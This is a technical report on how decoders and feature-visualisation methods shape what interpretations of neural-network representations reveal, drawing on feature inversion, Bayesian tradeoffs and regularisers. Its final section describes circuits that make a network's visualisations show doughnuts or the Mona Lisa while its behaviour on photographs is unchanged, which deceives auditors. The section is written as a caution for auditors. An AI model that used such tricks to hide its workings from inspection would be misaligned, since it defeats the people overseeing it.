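# How the choice of decoder shapes which features an interpretation reveals

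## Looking at a representation through a decoder

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next, until the last layer produces the network's answer. The activations in between carry the information the network has extracted from the input, but a person cannot read them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, therefore feed the activations into a second system that turns them into an image, a list of component features or an English sentence.

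The encoder is the network under study, up to the layer whose activations the researcher examines. The representation is the vector or grid of activations that the encoder produces at that layer for an input. In this report, a decoder is any procedure that turns a representation into something a person can inspect. Some decoders are trained networks, while others are search procedures with no learned components.

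### A photograph of a spoonbill

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) encoded a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, with VGG-VD-16, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The network takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and fc7, a layer near its end, reduces them to 4,096. Mahendran and Vedaldi then tried to reconstruct an image from the representation, a task known as feature inversion. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the encoder gave nearly the same representation for the adjusted image as for the photograph.

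They repeated this from different random starts and obtained four different pictures. The ones recovered from fc7 contain several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at various positions and sizes. At conv5_2, an earlier layer, the bird's pose changes only slightly from picture to picture, most visibly in the legs. The representation does not determine whatever varies among pictures that match it equally well. At fc7, that seems to include the number of birds and their positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) had already found the same scattering of copies in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, when they decoded a flamingo from late layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

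### The preimage and the prior

Networks discard information by design. Many layers replace every negative value with zero, so that −1 and −5 come out as the same number, and pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Training adds to the effect, since the right label for a spoonbill is the same wherever in the frame the bird stands. Many inputs therefore end in one representation, and the set of all of them is the preimage. With Φ for the encoder and x₀ for the photograph, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, write it as

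Φ⁻¹(Φ(x₀)) = {x : Φ(x) = Φ(x₀)}.

Requiring exact equality is too strict in practice, so *Readout Representation* (2025) defines the solution set as the inputs whose representations are closest to the target under a chosen distance measure. It applies this definition to both language and vision models.

The number of values in a representation does not determine how large its preimage is. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each. It turns 224 × 224 × 3 pixel values into 14 × 14 × 768 activations, which is 150,528 numbers on both sides. Such an encoder has room to keep everything in the image, but it can still map two different photographs to the same representation.

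Many of the images in a preimage look nothing like photographs. In their 2014 experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi added to the search a penalty that favoured smooth images. When they weakened it a hundredfold, the average mismatch at AlexNet's last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3% of the typical distance between two unrelated images' representations, but the pictures barely resembled natural images.

The representation narrows the set of possible images, and the decoder's prior, meaning what it treats as likely before it has any representation to work on, determines which of them it produces. A prior can be an explicit penalty, like the one on rough images, or it can be learned from training data, such as a million photographs. Less obviously, it can also come from the decoder's architecture. Ulyanov and colleagues generated images with a convolutional network that started with random, untrained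 weights, and adjusted those weights until the image fitted the representation. Such a network fits natural images much faster than noise, so its structure alone favours natural-looking results. They decoded one photograph from several layers of AlexNet using this prior, a smoothness penalty and a trained decoder, and the three methods gave different pictures. They argue that their own pictures are free of the bias that comes from learning. That is fair, but the pictures still reflect a bias towards images that a convolutional network fits quickly.

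The less the evidence constrains the input, the more the prior shapes the reconstruction. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) describes recovering a face from a noisy image with a generator trained only on bedrooms. Early in the search, the picture had the straight edges and box-like shapes of a room, but these faded into a face as the fit improved. The evidence was a degraded image rather than a network's activations, but any representation that tightly constrains the input should override the prior in the same way. A late layer such as fc7 does not constrain the input tightly, so the prior has far more influence there.

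Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects to preimage search because it finds some input that would give the same activations, whereas an interpreter usually wants to know what the feature extracted from this particular input. Shu's method works backwards through the network at the exact activations the original image produced, correcting the signal at each stage with linear maps fitted in advance. The result does not depend on a random start, but it draws on the original forward pass as well as the representation, so it shows something different from the spoonbill pictures.

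### Three questions about one picture

A reader might draw conclusions from a decoded picture about what the representation contains, what the network uses, or what the decoder has added. Evidence for one of these conclusions is often weak evidence for the others.

Allakhverdov and colleagues treat reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information a representation preserves. They trained the same kind of decoder on two families of image encoder: SigLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, and SigLIP 2, whose training adds captioning and the prediction of masked patches. SigLIP 2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions they tested. The comparison is persuasive because the decoding recipe was the same for both. Reconstruction quality is less reliable as an absolute measure, since a poor picture may result from a weak decoder and a good one may depend heavily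 on the decoder's prior.

Testing whether a network uses the information a decoder recovers requires intervening on the network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count from the vector for a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. But when they copied that vector from an image with two objects into the network as it processed an image with one, the answer did not change. In the middle layers, the classifier recovered the count poorly, yet copying the vector changed the answer. The task is artificial, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap. A simple readout could recover three quantities from a network trained on nested brackets,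 but the network relied on only one of them. So if a decoder recovers the colour of the spoonbill's legs from some layer, the colour may well be present there, but this does not show whether the label "spoonbill" depended on it.

A decoder can introduce two kinds of error, erasure and invented detail. Erasure occurs when the output lacks a feature that the representation encodes. Invented detail is a feature in the output that comes from the decoder's prior and not from the representation. Suppose that a layer encodes the bird's leg colour and nothing about the background. A decoder that showed grey legs instead of the encoded colour would have erased a feature, and one that placed the bird in a lake, because wading birds in its training photographs usually stood in lakes, would have invented one.

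### Sending the picture back through the encoder

In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained several decoders to recover photographs from FC6, a late layer of AlexNet, and varied the training objective. The decoder that minimised only pixel error gave blurry pictures, because it averaged over all the places where a detail might have been. They then added a second network that penalised unrealistic output. The pictures became sharp, but the objects in them were no longer the ones in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blur satisfied this objective.

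The standard way to look for such faults is the re-encoding check: pass the decoder's output back through the encoder and measure how close the result is to the original representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox report this distance together with the ordinary pixel error, on a scale where 100% is the average distance between two different test images. For FC6 the figures were:

| Decoder | Pixel error | Error after re-encoding |
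|---|---|---|
| Trained on pixel error alone | 46% | 79% |
| Trained on pixel error, realism and similarity of features | 55% | 48% |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's direct search | 80% | 19% |

The two columns rank the pictures in opposite orders. The blurry picture is closest to the photograph in pixels but furthest from it in AlexNet's representation. Some of the blur is justified, since the vector probably doesn't specify the exact position of every feather. But the blurry picture's AlexNet vector is very different from the photograph's, so the original vector must contain information that the blurry picture lacks, which is a sign of erasure. The low re-encoding error for direct search is less impressive than it looks, because the search directly minimises that error.

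A picture's quality does not show how closely it re-encodes to the target representation. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) compared six decoders on the representations of five current vision networks. On every network, the decoder FeatInv scored highest for image quality judged without reference to the original, but its pictures re-encoded further from the target than those from the paper's own decoder. Passing the re-encoding check doesn't show that a picture matches the original either, because every member of the preimage passes. If the encoder ignores backgrounds, the check would not reveal the invented lake.

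### The main families of decoder

Direct optimisation is the method behind the spoonbill pictures. It starts with an image, usually random noise, and changes its pixels until the encoder's response matches the target. It requires no training, and its prior comes from the penalties and the search procedure.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. To study an existing model, researchers use it as the encoder, freeze it, and train only the decoder on pairs of images and the model's representations of them. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, maps each input to a distribution over possible codes, described by a mean and a spread. A penalty pulls these distributions towards one standard distribution, so that a code drawn at random from the standard distribution also decodes to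 something plausible.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart. A researcher can feed the representation to the generator directly or search for the input code whose image fits the representation best. *Image Modeling* (2026) presents this search as a way to restrict the solution to a small space rich in meaning. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they generate new images by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. When a diffusion model is the decoder, the representation guides these steps, and different starting noise can yield different pictures for the same representation.

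All of these return a whole input. An image decoder has to colour every pixel, so where the representation holds no information, it must either average the possibilities or make up detail. A sparse dictionary instead returns a list of parts. Its usual form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of an SAE, called a latent, has an activation value and a direction, and researchers typically name it after the inputs that activate it most. The list depends on what the dictionary decomposes as well as on how it learns. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) decomposes hidden units' contributions to the output instead of their activations, and reports components that work better in targeted interventions on a vision transformer.

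Language-model decoders return text. A common design inserts the activation vector into a language model's input where a word would normally go, and has the model describe it. Like a list of parts, the description can omit things without any sign that they are missing. It can also include fluent statements that the vector doesn't support.

### Different pictures of the same model

These tools can disagree, so the choice among them matters. An early disagreement concerns a set of object detectors built on HOG, a hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in each small cell of an image. Each detector is a fixed set of weights that scores an image for one kind of object, such as a car, a bicycle or a bottle. Vondrick and colleagues made pictures of these detectors with HOGgle, a decoder that assembles its output from a dictionary of natural image patches. Mahendran and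 Vedaldi later made their own by feature visualisation, which searches for the image that most strongly activates a chosen detector while favouring smooth images. Their pictures show finer detail in the bicycle's wheel and the bottle's top, while the HOGgle pictures have stronger and straighter edges, for instance along the roof of the car.

Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that the straight edges may come from HOGgle's dictionary. The comparison does not isolate the dictionary's effect, because HOGgle also ignores the detector's negative weights, while their own search uses them. A reader who saw only the HOGgle picture could reasonably conclude that the car detector responds to a long, straight roofline, but would have less reason to think so from the other picture alone. Both teams worked competently on the same weights, and neither picture shows which edges came from the detector and which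 from the decoder.

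## Why different objectives give different pictures of one vector

Two decoders can disagree about a vector even if both work perfectly, because they minimise different kinds of error. Bayes' rule makes the differences precise. Let x be a possible input and h the representation. Before the decoder receives h, its prior gives each input a probability p(x). Given h, the probabilities become

p(x|h) ∝ p(h|x) p(x).

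The likelihood, p(h|x), is the probability that the encoder produces h when the input is x. The left-hand side is the posterior, which gives the probability of each candidate input given h. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, start from the same formula to recover images from medical scans and other indirect measurements. Most of the theory below comes from work on damaged or incomplete images, but it also applies to representations, with the encoder in place of the scanner.

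Most encoders are deterministic, so the likelihood of a single input is one if it produces h and zero otherwise. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the inputs that produce h (the preimage) and rescaled to sum to one. The likelihood of a broader property, such as being red, can fall anywhere between zero and one, because some red objects produce h and others do not.

Suppose a decoder's training data contain 1,000 objects, 900 red and 100 green. The encoder produces the vector h for 10% of the red objects and 40% of the green ones, or 90 red objects and 40 green. When the decoder receives h, the probability that the object is red is therefore 90/130, or 69%. A green object is four times as likely to produce h, but red is still the better guess because red objects are nine times as common.

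### What an ideal decoder of each kind returns

If we score red as 1 and green as 0, a decoder can also output a mixture of the two. A decoder trained on squared error does best by outputting the conditional mean, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. Here the mean is about 0.69, a mixture of red and green that no object in the training data has. Its expected squared error is 9/13 × 4/13 ≈ 0.213, the lowest possible.

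Textures and positions average out in the same way. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of black and white stripes, a plain grey image is only half as far from the pattern as the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width. If the representation does not fix where the stripes fall, grey is the safest answer, even though it contains no stripes. The average can also lie outside the preimage, because the encoder may map a muddy object or a grey field to a quite different vector. This helps explain why the blurry pictures from AlexNet's FC6 layer re-encoded so poorly.

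Direct optimisation searches for the input that minimises ‖Φ(x) − h‖² + P(x), where P is a penalty on unlikely inputs. If P is the negative logarithm of the prior, and any mismatch is treated as random noise, the minimum is the most probable input. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, describes one family of methods in this form, as a search for the image with the highest product of likelihood and prior. In the example, the search always returns red, which is wrong whenever the object was green, so its expected squared error is 4/13, or 0.308. Nothing in the picture indicates the 31% chance of green.

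The most probable image can also be atypical. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) assembled images from small tiles, each chosen at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, and then added noise. Only one tile in eleven is blank, but because all the blanks are identical, a blank tile is thousands of times more probable than any particular digit. As the noise increased, the most probable reconstruction became mostly blank. A search through a preimage could return a bland image for the same reason, even if nearly all the probability belonged to detailed images that differ from one another.

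A conditional generative model learns the distribution of inputs for each vector and samples from it. An ideal one returns a posterior sample, so it shows red in 69% of its pictures of h and green in 31%. The sample and the true colour are independent draws from the same distribution, so they differ with probability 2 × 9/13 × 4/13 = 0.426, twice the error of the conditional mean. A single sample is a worse guess than either of the other answers, but many samples show how uncertain the colour is.

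The effect of an adversarial loss depends on what the discriminator receives. If it receives only pictures, the loss rewards any realistic output, and the decoder can ignore h and show red 90% of the time, as in the training data. Blau and Michaeli point out that photographs drawn at random, with no connection to the input, would be perfectly realistic. If the discriminator receives each picture together with its vector, the ideal decoder again draws a sample from the posterior. The decoder that gave Dosovitskiy and Brox sharp pictures of the wrong objects fell short of this ideal, although its discriminator received the AlexNet features.

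### How the training data change the answer

A second decoder might train on 500 red objects and 500 green ones. The encoder has not changed, so 50 of the red objects and 200 of the green ones produce h, and an object that produces h now has an 80% chance of being green. The mean becomes a mostly green mixture, the most probable answer switches to green, and four in five samples are green.

| Red objects in the training data | Green-to-red odds before h | Green-to-red odds after h | Most probable colour | Green among samples |
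|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 : 9 | 4 : 9 | red | 31% |
| 80% | 1 : 4 | 1 : 1 | tie | 50% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 4 : 1 | green | 80% |
| 10% | 9 : 1 | 36 : 1 | green | 97% |

In every row, h multiplies the odds of green by four. This factor is the likelihood ratio, 40% divided by 10%, and it comes from the representation, while the odds before h come from the training data. A researcher who knows the proportion of colours in the training data and can draw enough samples from a good decoder can recover the factor by dividing the odds after h by the odds before it. The single most probable picture reveals much less. If 90% of the objects in the training data are red, a red answer shows only that the factor is below nine.

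The factor stays at four only if the two training sets contain the same kinds of red and green objects. If the red objects are mostly tomatoes in one set and mostly cars in the other, the share of them that produces h will probably differ too. The likelihood of h given an individual input depends only on the encoder, but its likelihood given a category such as "red" also depends on the mix of objects in that category. A comparison of two real datasets will therefore recover the ratio only approximately.

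If the encoder had produced h equally often for both colours, the factor would be one and the posterior would equal the prior. A sampling decoder would still show a definite colour every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this failure in brain decoding. When the signal carries little information, the output collapses to what is typical for the generator but still looks like a photograph.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, measured how the prior affects the restoration of cat and dog photographs. They trained an image generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, shrank test photographs to 8 by 8 pixels, and restored them with PULSE, which searches the generator's outputs for one that matches the small picture. PULSE restored 101 of 125 cats as dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs as cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, it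 restored 123 of 125 dogs as cats and one of 500 cats as a dog. The experiment used small photographs rather than activation vectors, but the reversal is what we would expect from the red and green example when a decoder returns the most probable answer.

Jalal and colleagues also tested a posterior sampler. With the mostly-dog generator, it got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. The near-equal numbers fit the theory, since an ideal sampler reconstructs cats as dogs exactly as often as dogs as cats. But the errors affected 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs. Sampling removes the extra bias from always choosing the likelier answer, but the rarer group still has a higher error rate. For two groups, they prove that sampling with a balanced prior equalises the error rates.

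### Why realism costs accuracy

Blau and Michaeli separate two qualities of a reconstruction. Distortion is its average difference from the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the distribution of the decoder's outputs matches the distribution of real images, regardless of the originals. The closer the match, the less often an ideal judge can tell a decoder's picture from a real one. If the two distributions are identical, the judge can only guess and is right half the time.

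In the example, suppose the encoder has just one other vector, which it produces for the remaining 870 objects, 810 red and 60 green. Averaged over both vectors, the three ideal decoders perform as follows.

| Decoder | Average squared error | How often an ideal judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.084 | 100% |
| Most probable colour | 0.100 | 55% |
| Posterior sample | 0.167 | 50% |

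The judge immediately detects every muddy mixture. The second decoder shows red for both vectors, so each of its pictures is plausible, and only the lack of green objects reveals the problem. The sampler reproduces the true proportions but is the least accurate of the three.

The conflict arises because several inputs fit the same vector. The answer with the lowest squared error lies between them, where there may be no real input. Other error measures can favour a realistic answer, but they still tend to favour safe answers too often, as the second decoder does with red. Blau and Michaeli prove that the tradeoff exists for every distortion measure, including distances between a network's features. It tends to be milder for measures that capture what an image depicts.

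They also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge small photographs, and none combined the highest accuracy with the highest realism. The most realistic ones had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, or almost double the squared error. Within a single design, one training setting can change the balance. When they trained a GAN to remove noise from images of digits and raised the weight on realism in steps from 0 to 0.3, its pictures gradually became sharper but less accurate.

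For squared error, a decoder can be fully realistic with at most twice the minimum error, and often with less. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derive the exact curve relating error to realism for one common measure of the distance between distributions. They show that another fully realistic decoder is often more accurate than posterior sampling. A weighted average of the outputs of the best decoders at the two ends of the curve gives an optimal decoder for any point between them.

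In the red and green example, a more accurate realistic decoder might show green only for h. To be realistic overall, it must show green in 10% of its pictures, and its average error is lowest if all of those are pictures of h, the vector for which green is more plausible. It then shows green in 77% of its pictures of h and never for the other vector. The average error falls from 0.167 to 0.138, but anyone who studied h through this decoder would conclude that h usually means green, although the odds are 9 to 4 in favor of red.

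For interpretation, then, realism has to hold for each vector separately. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, define realism in this way by comparing real and reconstructed images given the same observation. Only a posterior sampler meets this definition perfectly. They measure uncertainty by how widely the reconstruction's error spreads, and prove that under perfect realism it is at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Their bounds also rise faster in higher dimensions, which is a problem for images with thousands of pixels. The factor of two also appears in data compression. According to Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, it is exact for squared error when long sequences must look real as a whole and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

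### What a decoder cannot add

A decoder receives the representation and never the input itself, so the three form a chain, X → H → X̂, from input to representation to picture. The data-processing inequality says that information about the input cannot increase along such a chain:

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; H).

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When 90% of objects are red, determining an object's colour takes 0.469 bits on average. The encoder with two vectors supplies only 0.038 bits. The most probable picture carries none of this information because it is red for both vectors, and a single posterior sample carries about 0.003 bits. The conditional mean keeps all 0.038 bits because the two vectors give different mixtures, 69% and 93% red. In this case the least realistic picture preserves the most information, although a viewer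 might struggle to tell the two mixtures apart.

A decoder can add prior knowledge, such as that wheels are round or that most objects in its training data are red. This knowledge is often right. A decoder that ignored the vector and always showed red would get the colour right 90% of the time, so a match with the original photograph does not show that a detail came from the vector.

The encoder limits how large an invented detail can be. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) consider decoders that return only realistic outputs consistent with the measurement. They prove that the size of any false detail these decoders add is bounded by how far apart two realistic inputs with the same measurement can be. Such a decoder cannot invent a third leg if every realistic input in the preimage has two, but it can get the colour wrong if the preimage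 contains both red and green objects. They also show that some small inventions are unavoidable for any decoder that barely reacts to noise, or whose consistent outputs are all very similar. Better training alone cannot remove these errors, because they arise from the ambiguity of the measurement.

The inequality no longer applies if information about the input reaches the picture by another route. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) obtained convincing pictures from shuffled brain data by generating five candidates and keeping the one most similar to the true image, so the selection step supplied the information that the data lacked. A decoder can also get such information from its training set if that set includes the test photographs.

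A picture can still help a reader even though it contains less information than the vector. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) studied a simple two-class problem. Processing the data first cannot help an ideal classifier, but they prove that for any finite number of training examples, some processing step improves a practical one. The step removes variation that is irrelevant to the classes, which makes the remaining information easier to use. A person looking at 4,096 activations is much further from an ideal reader than that practical classifier is.

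### Where trained decoders depart from the ideal

Real decoders learn from limited data. In a training set of 50 objects with the original proportions, there is a 13% chance that no green object produces h, in which case the decoder has no evidence that h can mean green. High-dimensional representations make this worse, because the same vector rarely appears twice in the training data. The decoder has to generalise from similar vectors, so it averages over inputs whose vectors are close to h.

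Limited capacity has a similar effect. A network too small to compute the conditional mean learns the best approximation it can represent, which may be blurrier than the conditional mean itself.

Optimisation's penalties are also usually crude approximations of a prior. A smoothness penalty, for example, favours many images that look nothing like photographs. The search can also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Different random starts can produce several solutions, as they did for the spoonbill, but how often each one appears depends on the search procedure, so its frequency does not estimate its probability.

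Conditional generators have trouble learning to sample because the training data contain only one image for each vector. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that adding random noise to the generator's input does not solve this, since their loss does not require different pictures for the same vector. The generator can learn to ignore the noise and return the same picture for a given vector every time.

Even a method designed for sampling may behave more like a search for the most probable image. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion about Diffusion Posterior Sampling, a popular method that steers an existing diffusion model towards images that fit a measurement. Across 50 samples on a task that enlarges images eightfold, the method's average spread was 0.045 per pixel, compared with a reported 0.394 for StableSR, a diffusion model trained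 for this kind of task. The StableSR figure is doubtful because the paper gives the same number for it on an unrelated measure, but the paper's sample images also show much less variety from Diffusion Posterior Sampling. In the red and green example, such a decoder would show red nearly every time, and a researcher who took its pictures for samples would greatly underestimate the chance of green.

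Burns and Fridovich-Keil checked several diffusion samplers against a posterior computed directly from a finite set of training examples, which approaches the true posterior as the set grows. Some samplers committed too early to one kind of image and so produced the different kinds in the wrong proportions. Some also produced kinds that the measurement had ruled out. These errors occurred even with simple linear measurements and a single-peaked posterior, as long as the prior had several peaks. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) supplies reference samples from known posteriors for the same kind of test. Without such a check, a researcher who divides the prior out of a set of sampled colours may get a factor that reflects the sampler's errors as much as the representation.

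## Direct image optimisation and its regularisers

In direct optimisation, a researcher can change the penalties and search settings one at a time. This makes it fairly easy to trace a feature of the picture back to the prior.

### The search

To invert a representation h, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) minimised the following sum, apart from a scaling constant:

‖Φ(x) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λ₁R(x) + λ₂V(x).

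The fraction measures the mismatch between the candidate image's representation and the target. R subtracts the mean from the pixel values and sums the sixth powers of the results, which keeps the brightness within a normal range. V is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The search starts from random noise and reduces this sum step by step. Backpropagation gives the direction in which to change each pixel. It is normally used in training to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

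Feature visualisation uses the same loop, but the search tries to raise the activation of a chosen neuron or direction instead of reducing the mismatch. Chris Olah and colleagues helped make the method standard with *Feature Visualization* (2017), which shows the result for every channel of the image classifier GoogLeNet. More recently, *SALVE* (2025) applied it to the latents of sparse autoencoders, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied it to features inside diffusion models.

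### What each regulariser favours

Without restrictions, the search usually ends in high-frequency patterns that look like noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares them to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed in small ways to make a network err. Each pixel change raises the activation only slightly, but the search combines thousands of them. Photographs rarely contain such patterns, so training does little to control how the network responds to them. The patterns are evidence about the network, because the neuron does respond to them, but they reveal little about how it responds to photographs.

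Total variation makes these patterns expensive. For an image with pixel values x, it is

V(x) = Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²]^(β/2),

where the exponent β determines how heavily large jumps count. In a single row of eleven pixels, the penalty works out as follows.

| Row of pixels | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0 | 0 |
| One sharp edge from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even ramp from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
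| Alternating 0 and 1 | 10 | 10 |

Fine texture receives the largest penalty in both columns, so it disappears unless the representation strongly requires it. With β = 1, a sharp edge is penalised no more than a ramp, which favours flat patches with clear borders. This setting also produced isolated bright or dark spikes in Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures, because a sharp change around a tiny area has a short border and so adds only a small penalty. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

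The strength of the penalty matters as much as its form. At AlexNet's first layer, making the penalty a hundred times stronger raised the re-encoding error from 10% to 41%. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the weakest setting for the first six of the network's 20 stages and the strongest for the last eight, partly because the stronger penalty made pictures from late layers easier to interpret. Their pictures become fuzzier with depth, and some of this may come from the penalty rather than the network.

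A penalty that favours flat areas can also be informative. In one experiment that inverted only a central 5 by 5 block of positions in a layer, the penalty left blank the parts of the image that did not affect those activations. The remaining picture was sometimes much smaller than the area the block could in principle respond to.

Another common regulariser shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step. Noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions lose their effect, while larger shapes survive. This could also hide a neuron's real preference for an exact position or angle.

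With the deep image prior, the search adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional generator instead of the pixels. The generator builds the image by enlarging coarse maps, so neighbouring pixels draw on shared values and tend to form smooth local structure. Ulyanov and colleagues found that this prior gave much better inversions than total variation.

This prior depends on when the search stops. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves that stopping early removes noise, because the generator fits the natural part of an image first. A large enough generator can eventually fit the noise too. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) reports a very strong image prior without convolution, from a network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates.

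### Matching the activations of real images

These regularisers restrict the pixels but do not limit how strongly the network responds. In modern networks, the search often repeats the same eye or patch of fur across the whole image, since each copy raises the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead optimises the image so that its activations are distributed like those of real images.

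VITAL starts with reference images, by default 50 photographs of the class. For an inner neuron, it uses the image patches that activate the neuron most. In each channel of several layers, it sorts each reference image's activations by size and averages the sorted lists. It then matches the candidate image's activations to this averaged list by rank and reduces the squared differences between them. For example, if the averaged list is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and the candidate has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions, their targets are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. High activations can occur at any position, but a picture with twenty eyes would be penalised for having too many of them.

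For inner neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron. Otherwise, a neuron that detects beaks might get a picture full of grass, because grass is common in photographs of birds. The weighting can also change pictures of whole classes. The picture for the mushroom class "agaric" then shows mainly the cap and the spore colour, and the rest of the mushroom fades. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making a picture recognisable to people and making it faithful to the model's reasoning.

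They tested the pictures on ResNet50, the image classifier under study, and on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions. The comparison included three older methods: DeepInversion, which also uses feature statistics; Fourier optimisation, which adjusts the waves that make up an image; and MACO, which fixes the strength of those waves at values typical of photographs.

| Pictures from | ResNet50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class |
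|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier optimisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |

The CLIP scores show that VITAL's pictures are easy to recognise, but not that they are faithful to the network. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures and 64.8% of real photographs, presumably because the pictures are more typical of their class.

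People also found VITAL's pictures clearer. In a study with 58 participants, they received far more high ratings than those of rival methods, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the correct class. A second study, with 42 participants, tested understanding more directly, by measuring whether the pictures helped people predict how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a neuron. For inner neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier optimisation. This gap is much smaller than the one in the CLIP scores, and the study covered only nine inner neurons.

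The reference images act as a prior. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still recognised 99.9% of them. The network had not changed, so the references caused the entire decline, which ResNet50's own score did not reflect. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes VITAL among the methods whose hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases. Görgün and colleagues make a similar objection to searches inside a GAN's latent space, where it is unclear which features come from the network and which from the generator.

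### Can a visualisation mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant data. They made such a change by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet).

Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts, with activations f and d. A small classifier outputs e = 1 for a photograph and e = 0 for an image from a visualisation search. With a large constant k, the new unit computes

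A = max(0, d − ke) + max(0, f − k(1 − e)).

For a photograph, the doughnut term is zero and A equals f. During a visualisation search, the feather term is zero and A equals d. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The classifier was right on 99.49% of test images, which included intermediate steps of the search. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer, which let them shuffle its visualisations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

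A second method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so the method adds units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the range seen in photographs. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualisations nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both methods require someone to alter the network on purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who knew about a particular trick could detect it fairly easily. But the results are a serious warning for an outside auditor who relies on visualisations alone.

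To test an unaltered network, they compared how Inception-V1 processed visualisations and photographs of the same class. They measured the similarity of the activations in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In many of the low-scoring layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to the visualisations of the "cat" unit than to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza.

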